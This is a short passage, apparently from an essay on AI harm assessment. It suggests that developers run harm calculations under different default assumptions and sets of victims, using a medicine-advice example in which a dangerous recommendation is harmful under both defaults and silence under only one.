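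If the parameters can express the disagreement, a developer could run the calculation with several defaults and sets of victims, and publish the results. In the table above, recommending a dangerous mixture of medicines is harmful under both defaults, but saying nothing is harmful under only one, so the developer would need to discuss that second case with the people who will use the system.
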